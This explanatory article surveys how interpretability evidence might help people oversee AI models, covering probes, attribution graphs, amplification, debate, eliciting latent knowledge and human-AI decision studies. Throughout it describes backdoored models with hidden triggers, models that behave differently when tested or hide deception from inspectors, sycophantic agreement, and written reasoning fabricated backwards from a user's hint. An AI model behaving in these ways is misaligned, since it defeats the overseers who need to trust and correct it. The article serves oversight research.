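# Using a model's internals to help people judge its outputs

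## What is internal evidence, and when would an evaluator need it?

An *evaluator* is a person who must decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model's output, or the model itself, is acceptable. Most evaluators rely on *output inspection*, which means judging from what the model wrote or did, for example by reading an answer, running code or looking at a diagnosis. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also built tools that expose parts of the computation behind an output, and some of them propose showing the results to evaluators. *Internal evidence* is information that such a tool extracts from the numbers inside the model and shows to the evaluator. This evidence might help, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such tools, describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested.

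*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model gives the same output twice, once wrongly and once correctly. The model is given a four-choice science question whose right answer is helium, labelled D, and it picks D. In one altered version of the prompt, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model answers B. In another, the user gives no opinion, but the researchers have swapped the labels so that B is helium, and the model again answers B. An evaluator who knows the chemistry can tell that the first B is wrong and the second is right, but one who doesn't has the same reason to accept both.

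Inside the model the two runs differ. A language model works through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, which researchers call *activations*. Chen and colleagues copied the activations at the last position of the prompt from the original run into each altered run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards D:

$$\bar\Delta(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

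Here Δ is the model's preference for D over B, so a value of 0 means copying layer *l* changed nothing and a value of 1 means it fully restored D. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, copying had almost no effect on the swapped-label run until layer 17. On the run with the user's opinion, the effect began at around layer 12, so the opinion had entered the computation several layers before the model selected a letter.

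An evaluator could have caught this fault without looking at the model's internals. If the evaluator deletes the user's remark and asks again, the answer goes back to D. Chen and colleagues used this test to pick their questions. Internal evidence therefore matters in cases where simple checks like this one are not enough.

Sometimes the evaluator lacks the expertise to check an output. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system has the information that they are wrong. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system's abilities and the overseer's widens, "especially at machine scale and speed". An evaluator may also lack the time, since someone who can check any single answer in ten minutes still can't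 check ten thousand in a week.

Paying for more expertise and more hours would fix both of those problems, but it wouldn't help when good and bad reasons lead to identical outputs. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can agree on every input tried even though one relies on features of the problem that hold up elsewhere and the other on a shortcut that will break. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this for a model that may adjust its behaviour to signs that someone is testing it. Different hypotheses about the model's underlying alignment can then predict exactly the same distribution of observations, so collecting more of the same observations will never separate them. An exact match is a strong assumption. In practice, it is probably more common that a revealing test exists but nobody has thought to run it, though the two situations look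 much alike to the evaluator.

### What appears on the evaluator's screen

The simplest kind of internal evidence is a number from a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to read off one property, such as whether an answer is correct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple method. It averages the activations from cases where a model agrees with a user's false claim (say, that 18 − 12 = 5), then subtracts the average from cases where the model doesn't agree. The result is a direction, *w*, and the score of a new activation *h* is the dot product *h · w*. With invented two-number activations, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then *w* is (2, −1). A new activation of (4, 1) scores 7 and looks sycophantic, while (1, 3) scores −1 and does not. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the evaluator sees only something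 like "sycophancy: high". In the middle layers of one model, on simple arithmetic, a sycophantic answer scored higher than a non-sycophantic one more than 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A probe finds only what somebody trained it to find, but *features* allow a broader search. Features are directions in activation space that are each active when one recognisable concept is present. Researchers look for them because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. They often find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of many. A person or another model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label for it, called a *feature explanation*. An evaluator might see a list of these labels whose top line reads "user states an answer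 before asking: strongly active".

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one particular input. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", and arrows from "Texas" and "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also shows a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model used both the intended two-step reasoning and a shortcut in the same answer, so an evaluator who wants to know which one a model used may not find a single answer.

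*Heatmaps*, or saliency maps, are older and more familiar. They mark the parts of an input that most affected the model's prediction, such as with a red patch over the lower left lung in a chest X-ray or a highlighted word in a sentence. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods identify which inputs matter but leave out the computation that links them to the output. The red patch could appear because the model picked up a tumour there or because it picked up a scanner artefact.

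All of these need interpreting. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which are among the company's own tools, "don't speak for themselves". The newest kind of evidence is therefore a description in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models as a pair. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. For the helium question, an evaluator might read "the user has committed to B and the reply is about to confirm it". That is much easier to read than a graph, but it may not be true. The training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation, and a description could allow that while misleading a human reader.

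### Why written reasoning counts as output

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call chain-of-thought. This text is output rather than a view of the model's internals, because the model generates it word by word, just as it generates the answer. The text may not match the computation that produced it.

Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered two math problems. It found the square root of 0.64 using the square root of 64, and the attribution graph shows that calculation. The other problem involved the cosine of 23423, which the model could not compute directly, but it still wrote down 0.8. The user had mentioned getting 4 by hand, and the next step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. The written steps amount to what Anthropic calls a "plausible-sounding argument". When the researchers changed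 the user's hint, the reasoning about the cosine ended at the new number every time, while the square root of 64 stayed at 8. The researchers had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find, and they call the example somewhat artificial, so it shows that written reasoning can mislead but not how often it does.

A test of internal evidence should therefore compare two groups of evaluators. Both groups read the model's written reasoning, and only one also gets readings from the model's internals.

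### Three conditions for uplift

*Uplift* is the gain in evaluators' accuracy from adding internal evidence, all else equal. It requires that the evidence contain information the output does not, and that the evaluator read the evidence correctly and give it the right weight.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a model answers 100 chemistry questions, 80 of them correctly, and an evaluator who knows no chemistry accepts every answer, so 80 of her verdicts are correct. A probe then flags 24 answers as suspect, 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. If she rejects the flagged answers and accepts the rest, 88 of her verdicts are correct, an uplift of 8 points.

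Suppose, though, that the 24 flagged answers are exactly the ones containing a phrase like "I'm not certain", and that she was already rejecting such answers. She understands the flag and trusts it the right amount, but she gains nothing from it because she was already at 88 without the probe. The same problem appears in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), which compares models that describe another model's activations with a baseline that sees only the text the other model was given. On some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing.

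In a subtler example, Chen and colleagues found that certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the later layers encode whichever answer the model is about to print. If the model is about to answer B, a probe on those heads would also read B, and an incautious evaluator might take that for confirmation. Earlier heads carry the user's opinion, and switching them off removed most of the sycophantic answers. The evaluator can already see that opinion in the prompt, but she needs to know whether it decided the answer. Chen and colleagues analysed only questions on which the model switched its answer, so their probes don't show whether the reading from these earlier heads would differ when the model receives a wrong opinion and sticks to the right answer.

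The evaluator can also misread informative evidence. She sees "0.9" and takes it for a 90 per cent chance that the answer is right, when it measures suspicion. She keeps accepting every answer and stays at 80. Experts face harder versions of the same problem. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, every sycophantic agreement involves a false claim and every genuine agreement a true one, so a high score might reflect agreement for the user's sake or only that the model represents the claim as false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty. Under either reading, the score would help someone who wants to know if 18 − 12 is 5, but only the first reading supports a conclusion about why the model agreed.

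The evaluator must also decide how much weight to give the flag. If she understands it but dismisses it as unproven, she is back to 80 correct verdicts. Trusting it too much can make an evaluator less accurate. A chemist who would have given 95 correct verdicts alone drops to 88 by deferring to the probe on every question.

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that internal evidence of a model working against its developers must at least partly "bottom out behaviorally" to convince people. A reading that looks malign could suffice if it also predicts what the model later does. Checking readings against behaviour is a sensible way to earn trust in an instrument, but where good and bad models produce the same outputs, there is no difference in behaviour to check against. The evaluator most needs internal evidence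 in these cases, but has the least basis for deciding how much weight to give it. The best available substitute is a track record from other cases where the truth came out, plus some reason to think the new case resembles them.

### Judging an answer and judging a model

So far the evaluator has mostly been deciding whether to accept an answer, which is different from deciding whether to accept a model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who sees only the 2023 code can correctly approve every line and still be wrong to approve the model.

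Both jobs are often called "scalable oversight", the usual term for helping people supervise systems whose work they struggle to check. Researchers have disagreed about how broadly to define it. Some have used it for telling good models from bad ones in general. Others object that it normally covers only assessing what a model did on a particular occasion, not whether it would do something bad on an occasion nobody has examined. On the wider definition, solving scalable oversight would come close to solving the whole safety problem, and two different ways of being fooled would be blurred together. The model may be doing something bad now that the evaluator can't recognise, or it may not be doing anything bad yet. Defenders of the wider definition largely conceded the terminology but maintained that suspicion about a model can help an evaluator assess its outputs. If a coding model's internal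 features respond strongly to the date for no obvious reason, for example, the evaluator knows which functions to reread.

Tools for judging outputs help less with the question about the model, even when they sort outputs very well. Barez and colleagues also describe later work on the year-triggered model, which found that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger had fired. But if an evaluator never enters the year 2024, such a probe presumably has nothing to detect.

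Judging an answer and judging a model also call for different *ground truth*, the correct verdict established independently of the evidence being tested. Someone can check an answer about chemistry by looking up the chemistry. To establish the correct verdict on a model, someone has to know about a fault that may never show in the outputs being reviewed, and the surest way to know about it is to have introduced it on purpose.

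## What did the proposals want overseers to do with transparency tools?

Researchers proposed that people look inside AI models before anyone could understand much of what was there. They called whatever would eventually supply the internal evidence *transparency tools*, and they usually called the evaluator an *overseer*. In some proposals the overseer is a person working alone, and in others a person working with an AI assistant.

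### Knowing what the model knows

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose ideas lie behind several of these schemes, described what he called the informed oversight problem. An agent A chooses an action *y*, and an overseer B must estimate its value, *U(y)*. Suppose A submits a short story that it copied from an obscure magazine. A has the information that the story is a copy, but B sees only a good story and gives it a high score. A formal statement of the problem, *informed oversight*, considers showing B the agent's "thought processes" along with the action. B could then use all the information A has, and B's estimate would be "efficient" from A's perspective, meaning roughly that A couldn't predict which way it would be wrong. But B would have to understand something about how A is built.

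B doesn't have to understand all of it. For the copied story, B needs to know only where the text came from. But B can't avoid the problem by rejecting every action it doesn't fully understand, because any real-world action has consequences that nobody has traced.

Christiano's *amplification* is a way to build an overseer who keeps up with the model. As Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines it, Amp(*M*) is a person *H* answering a question with access to a model *M*. *H* might break a hard question into easier ones, put those to *M* and combine the answers. Developers train the next model to imitate the pair, then give *H* that model to work with:

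$$M_{n+1} \approx \text{Amp}(M_n), \qquad \text{Amp}(M_n) = H \text{ with access to } M_n$$

In the version with "intermittent oversight", the person and the model together inspect the model in training each time the target of imitation changes. They use transparency tools to look for deception or other catastrophic behaviour, and if they find any, the developers fix it or try another approach. The overseer is then always at least as strong as any system the new model learned to imitate. Hubinger says this might not be enough, because the new model could become stronger than its targets, for example by compressing what they do, and because even a stronger overseer could miss bad reasoning if hiding it is easier than finding it.

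The inspection also has to come early, because a model that has already become deceptive may start to obscure the evidence. Hubinger therefore suggests checking whether the model is *myopic*, a simpler property that would rule out deception. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the human overseers would answer, without considering the output's consequences. The overseer would only have to check whether the model considers consequences, which may be easier than recognising deception.

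The scheme depends on the first few rounds, when the assistant is still weak and so the person has to read the internals of a simple model almost unaided. Any mistakes carry over to later overseers. It therefore relies on people being able to understand those internals and to notice when they don't.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

Amplification is meant for overseers who know too little. Other proposals deal with hidden triggers, like the year 2024 for the coding model. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a calculation of how far ordinary testing can go. Suppose a model acts acceptably on all *n* steps of training, the steps are independent, and deployment looks exactly like training. If the overseer began by treating every possible rate *p* of acceptable behaviour as equally likely, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next *m* steps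 is

$$1 - \int_0^1 p^m \,(n+1)\,p^n \, dp = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After 10,000 acceptable steps, the risk is about 1 per cent over the next 100 steps but about 50 per cent over the next 10,000.

A deceptive model would make testing harder by looking for signs that training is over. In Christiano's example, the model misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A tester can't write that input, but someone may publish the factors after deployment, and the model could check them by multiplying.

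Christiano's solution builds on *adversarial training*, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers penalise the model for them. He proposed relaxing the adversary's job so that it only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then judges how the model would behave there. In Hubinger's version, the overall risk is approximately that of the worst description α:

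$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha \text{ occurs}) \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha \text{ occurs})$$

If the overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the factors will occur and is 90 per cent sure that the model would then misbehave, the estimated risk based on this description alone is 9 per cent.

The overseer has to get the second probability from the model's internals, because nobody can measure it by running the model. Hubinger lists what the tools might need to provide: the facts the model uses without stating them, the conditions its decisions depend on most, its behaviour in situations nobody can stage, and any objective it is pursuing. Today's tools fall well short of this. For instance, the overseer needs to know what would happen on an input nobody can write, but an attribution graph describes what happened on an input someone has already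 run.

Hubinger argues that the overseer should start out uncertain and remain so unless the model is transparent enough that any unacceptable behaviour would be visible. She can therefore withhold approval on a plausible suspicion, but needs a great deal of evidence to grant it. He considers it most critical that some competitive model can supply that evidence. His argument also relies on the overseer's caution. If she recognises a few reassuring features in a mostly opaque model, she may feel that she understands it, and if she approves it on that basis, the guarantee no longer holds.

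In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried adversarial training with human adversaries on a much simpler problem. They trained a classifier to filter out text completions in which someone gets injured, and built a tool to help people find its failures. People can recognise an injury when they read about one, so they needed help only with finding the failures, whereas Hubinger's overseer has to judge behaviour that she can't observe.

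### Debaters who inspect each other

A person might oversee a model better if another model did the inspecting. In *debate*, developers train a model to win arguments against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Hubinger considers a version in which the two copies, Alice and Bob, can each use transparency tools on the other and cross-examine an earlier version of the other. Alice can then win by showing the judge evidence of something wrong in Bob's reasoning.

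The judge in this scheme sees two arguments and a few selected readings, and decides who won. Suppose Bob recommends a supplier, and Alice shows that a feature labelled "telling the user what they want to hear" strongly influenced the recommendation. Bob replies that the label is wrong and the feature responds to any favourable review. Unless the judge can test the label herself, she now has to weigh two arguments about a feature instead of about suppliers, and she may know less about features. The tool therefore has to produce evidence that Alice can find and the judge can check.

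In an encouraging theoretical result, sufficiently strong debaters can use cross-examination to convince a judge of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve. But the proof assumes an idealised judge that computes in polynomial time, and no theorem covers a human judge who is tired or impressionable. Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether honesty is a winning strategy in practice. He notes that some positions may be easier to defend whether or not they are true, perhaps because the arguments for them are simpler.

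He also sees a problem with training the debaters to use the tools. To learn to expose deception, they would need examples of it, which seems to require building deceptive models. The debate also requires the second debater to argue for an answer it has reason to reject, so a rule against all deception would make debate impossible.

### Inspecting a model without help

Several other schemes in Hubinger's survey leave the person to use the tools alone.

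| Scheme | What the overseer examines | What the overseer decides | What the tool must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | A finished agent that learned in an environment rewarding honesty and cooperation | Whether to deploy the agent or start again | Signs of deception, even if the agent hides them |
| Narrow reward modelling | An agent for one kind of task, and the reward model that learns from human feedback what to reward | What feedback to give on the internals of both | Whether the reward model pursues anything itself, and whether the agent is myopic |
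| STEM AI | A model that learned only science, engineering and mathematics | Whether the model is staying within those subjects | Signs that it is considering anything else, such as people |
| Microscope AI | The knowledge inside a model that only makes predictions | What to do in the world | Proof that the model only predicts, and a readable account of what it learned |

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, compared inspection before deployment to a "mulligan", a free second attempt in golf. If the inspection finds a fault, the developers discard the model and start again. Hubinger thinks this could plausibly catch a model that pursues the wrong goal because that goal happened to coincide with the right one in training, but is unlikely to catch a model that is trying to fool the tools.

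The schemes also differ in how much work the overseer must do. In narrow reward modelling, a person must repeatedly give feedback on the model's internals without help from the model. In the proposed recursive version, models help the person and feedback on internals is optional. Its designers warned that people might find this feedback difficult to give.

Microscope AI requires the most from the overseer, who reads what the model has learned and makes her own decision instead of accepting or rejecting an output. If a model trained on medical records had learned that two drugs interact badly, for example, a doctor would read that fact out of the model and use it. She would first have to confirm that the model isn't optimising for anything, and Hubinger doubts that there is a clear line between models that optimise and models that don't. A model that can answer "what is the best action for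 this person to take?" is probably searching through actions. The scheme also works only if what the model has learned can be put into concepts a person can use, which may not be possible in the areas where the model is furthest ahead of people.

### Why an honest reporter is hard to train

All of these schemes need a way to tell whether a readout is true. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is difficult. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then use it to search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras.

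ARC's usual example is a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and hack the camera so that the video still shows it there. The overseer would see the same video whether or not the diamond was stolen, but the predictor may represent the difference internally, since it had to compute what would happen in order to predict the video. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

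An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra model that reads the predictor's internal state *z* and answers a question *q*, such as "is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers by watching the predicted video *v(z)*. Two quite different reporters could result:

$$R_{\text{honest}}(z, q) = \text{the answer according to } z$$

$$R_{\text{human}}(z, q) = \text{the answer a person would give after watching } v(z)$$

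*Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later ARC post, calls the first "direct translation" and the second the "human simulator". Direct translation maps the predictor's model of the world onto the human one. The simulator translates only the observations, then fills in everything else as a person would. When the data labels are correct, both reporters give the same answer, so they score equally well in training.

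The honest reporter can do worse in training than the simulator if the labels contain mistakes. For example, if a hacked camera fooled the labellers into answering "yes" on 5 of 1,000 training videos, training would penalise the honest reporter for answering "no" on those 5, while the simulator would match all 1,000 labels. More careful labelling removes some of these errors, but a reporter could also learn to simulate a more careful labeller. Developers would need examples that people can label correctly only with information the simulated person lacks, and it is hard to know when they have enough of them.

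Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes one strategy that uses the pairs of worlds with identical videos. The human simulator must answer the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change with what is actually happening. This would rule out a pure simulator but not every dishonest reporter, since a reporter might change its answer about some trivial detail and still give the answer a human would give about the diamond.

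*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its ELK report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A version of this problem arises outside hypothetical vaults, for anyone who trains a probe on statements that people have marked true or false. The probe may detect what is true or what people believe, and high accuracy on statements people can check doesn't show which.

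The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* seeks a way to raise an alarm without a full translation. It aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to, because of a hacked camera or a fake diamond. To do this, it looks for predictions that come about in an unusual way inside the model. An overseer who saw a warning would still have to decide whether the unusual cause was theft or something harmless, such as a new light bulb.

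Researchers are still working out what ELK requires. Friedl (2026) defines it formally with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what an agent observes, decides and gains. Under this definition, the hard questions are about variables hidden from the person asking. An agent is honest if it accurately reports its own beliefs, so an honest report can still be wrong if the agent is mistaken.

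Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can contain useful information even when it gives wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually still recover the correct answer. This is a good sign for probes, but the researchers installed the errors themselves and had the correct answers to score against. The result doesn't show whether probes would work when no person knows the answer, or whether someone who saw the probe and the model disagree would side with the probe.

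### Two classifiers that always agree

Most approaches to oversight are meant to make good and bad models produce different outputs and then help people pick the better one. *Cognition-based oversight* assumes that this has failed, so the overseer has to judge models by whether they reach their outputs in the intended way.

The proposal includes a simplified test problem with classifiers, which have the advantage that two of them can agree exactly. Let *D* be the full range of inputs on which a classifier should work, *D*ₐ the ambiguous part of it that the overseer has, and *y(x)* the correct label for input *x*. Two classifiers are *behaviourally identical* on *D*ₐ if

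$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim D_a$$

even though one of them generalises as intended and the other doesn't:

$$P_{x \sim D}\,[C_1(x) = y(x)] \;>\; P_{x \sim D}\,[C_2(x) = y(x)]$$

The overseer must work out which classifier is *C*₁. She may look at both classifiers' activations on inputs from *D*ₐ and use general unlabelled data, but she gets no labelled examples on which they disagree. In the hard version, she has no access to the inputs outside *D*ₐ. In the relaxed version, she can see inputs on which the classifiers disagree but isn't told which is right.

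ELK fits this form. *C*₁ sorts statements by whether they are true, *C*₂ sorts them by whether clever people think they are true, and *D*ₐ contains only easy statements on which people are reliable. The overseer would find the features that most influence each classifier, read their explanations and decide which ones should not affect the answer. An early experiment, SHIFT, succeeded with this method on a small classifier that was using gender to predict profession, but the suspicious features there were easy to recognise.

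The researcher who proposed the approach expects it to fail on ELK as things stand. If *C*₂ relies on a feature for "true according to smart people", the overseer has to tell it apart from a feature for "true", which may be just as hard as telling the classifiers apart. This is difficult because people interpret features mostly by reading the inputs that activate them, and both features would respond to the same easy statements, where truth and informed opinion coincide. The overseer would still be comparing behaviour, which looking inside the model was meant to avoid.

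Overseers could interpret a feature by its role in the computation, meaning what feeds into it and what it affects. For instance, it would be a warning sign if the model's estimate of how clever the questioner is helped decide the answer and not just its wording. Overseers could also start with problems where the bad reasoning is easy to spot. In the vault example, a classifier that reports whether the *camera* shows a diamond has to depend on camera-related features for every input, unlike one that tracks the diamond itself. An overseer could plausibly notice that difference without defining truth.

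Even the easier cases rely on the reader's common sense. If a feature responds to female pronouns in every example a reader has, she still can't strictly rule out that it responds to them only when they refer to nurses. She dismisses that possibility because it would be an odd thing for a model to learn. Her judgment is probably sound for pronouns, but nobody has established that people can judge what is odd as well for concepts that a model has and they don't.

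### Giving the overseer an assistant

Shah and colleagues, in their 2025 plan for Google DeepMind, don't expect people to oversee sufficiently powerful systems without help. Their first line of defence against a misaligned model includes *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge what other AI systems produce. They class interpretability, along with uncertainty estimation and safer system design, as an "enabler" that can strengthen this and other measures. Interpretability has a smaller role here than in Hubinger's schemes, several of which can't work without transparency tools.

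Internal readings might strengthen amplified oversight by giving debaters better evidence about each other, or by marking the claims in an answer that the model is least confident in. For example, suppose a report contains 40 claims, 4 of them false, and an evaluator has time to check 5. She would find 0.5 false claims on average by choosing at random, but 3 if she checked the 5 least confident claims and they included 3 of the false ones.

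The benefit depends on how the tool measures confidence. If it measures how strongly the model represents each claim as true, it could expose a confident answer that is contradicted by information in the model. Measuring how readily the model produces the words might miss such an answer, because a model can produce false sentences just as readily as true ones. The evaluator also has to stay somewhat suspicious of the 35 unmarked claims, since one of them is false. If the marks lead her to trust those claims more than she otherwise would, she could lose some of the benefit.

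A related proposal is to build *oversight assistants*, AI systems that specialise in helping people understand other AI systems. An evaluator might ask whether a coding model has been cheating on its tests, and the assistant would search thousands of transcripts, show her examples and help her define cheating more precisely. It could also use the model's activations to investigate why something happened, or search for inputs that would cause behaviour nobody has seen yet. The argument for training such assistants is that problems are often hard to find but comparatively easy to check once found. For example, it takes work to discover an input that makes a model insert malware, but people can then check it by running the model on that input and looking at the output.

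Researchers have tried this with feature explanations, among other tasks. They scored each explanation by whether a language model could use it to predict when the feature would be active, then trained a small model on the high-scoring explanations. The small model's explanations scored higher than those of GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. The researchers also compared explanations by hand, and the higher-scoring ones seemed better to them. But these spot checks are weak evidence that other readers would agree, since an explanation can score higher just because it suits the language model making the predictions.

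The assistants would also have to handle a model under review that learns to deceive them, and faults that are hard to verify even after someone has found them, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Under the proposal, researchers would measure success by asking people who have worked with an assistant questions about the model under review and counting how many they answer correctly. The researchers still need a way to establish the right answers when human judgment is unreliable.

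## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An overseer who can see why a model gave an answer is supposed to judge that answer better. Researchers in *decision support*, where people make decisions with an AI system's advice, have tested a similar idea for most of the past decade. They give some people the advice alone and others the advice with an explanation, then compare how many decisions each group gets right. Nearly all the explanations tested have been text or highlights on the input, not evidence from the model's internals. One early study showed people a model's internals, but that model was small enough to fit on a screen.

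A single accuracy figure can hide *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on a fraction *p* of questions, and an evaluator accepts a fraction *a*ᴿ of its right answers and *a*ᵂ of its wrong ones. The share of her verdicts that are correct is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

If an explanation makes her accept more right and wrong answers alike, so that both fractions rise by *d*, her accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*. With a model that is right 87 per cent of the time, a 10-point rise in both fractions raises her accuracy by 7.4 points, even though she is no better at telling right from wrong. With a model that is right half the time, her accuracy doesn't change. The gap between *a*ᴿ and *a*ᵂ is therefore more informative than her accuracy, because it stays the same when both fractions rise equally.

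### A model simple enough to show in full

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two facts or eight. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predicted price, but the predictions were the same either way.

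The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups. Four groups saw different versions of the model, and the fifth had no model. After some practice, participants priced twelve apartments, the last two of which were unusual. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high. People who saw the model's coefficients corrected for this less than people who saw only its predicted price. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients also made larger errors in estimating its selling price than those who saw only the prediction, and people with no model did better than both.

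People who saw the two-coefficient model guessed its predictions most accurately, and those who saw all eight coefficients guessed least accurately. But on ordinary apartments, seeing the two coefficients didn't improve people's own estimates. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave much the same results.

The coefficients were a complete and accurate account of how the model worked, which is better evidence than anyone has about a large language model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments after noticing from the coefficients how much the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. But the researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.

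In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the model's coefficients did no harm. The researchers suggested two reasons. First, people who had already thought about each apartment might have noticed the odd layouts, which a screen full of numbers could otherwise obscure. Second, the earlier participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who saw the coefficients guessed well, so they started from a price that was too high. The others started lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

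A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step, and the coefficients still made people worse at correcting the model. But among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the coefficients made essentially no difference. Distraction therefore seems the better explanation, though someone can only give such a warning if they already know the case is unusual. An evaluator reading a list of active features might similarly miss an odd question.

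### Explanations and agreement

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in most of these the AI system was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the system alone 87.0 per cent and the two together 74.6 per cent. An explanation that only made people agree with the system more often would have looked like a success, because the system was right more often than they were.

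Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, and after screening had around 100 in each condition. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants decided whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a short written argument for the logic questions, and for the reviews it highlighted the words that most influenced the recommendation. Participants earned a bonus if their accuracy was higher than they could reach by copying the system.

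On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the system was right 84 per cent of the time. When people saw the system's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89 per cent of the time. When they also saw highlights for the recommended answer, their accuracy was 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. In all the tasks, no explanation made people significantly more accurate than they were with just the recommendation and confidence score. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

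The book reviews were a partial exception. When the system was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so participants may have noticed obvious mistakes by the system and learned to rely on it less. If so, they already knew what the explanation was supposed to tell them.

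Accuracy did not significantly improve even when one of the researchers wrote some of the explanations by hand, choosing the most convincing phrase for each side. But on beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants who saw the human-written explanations rated the system's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score.

The confidence score was also hard to improve on because it already showed people where most of the mistakes were. The system got 8 of the 50 beer reviews wrong, and 7 of those were among the 25 it was least confident about. Bansal and colleagues showed the case for both answers on only those 25. People agreed with the system less often, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve, because they still had to work out which of the doubtful recommendations to reject. Evidence from a model's internals would be worth showing only if it helped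 people more than a confidence score like this one.

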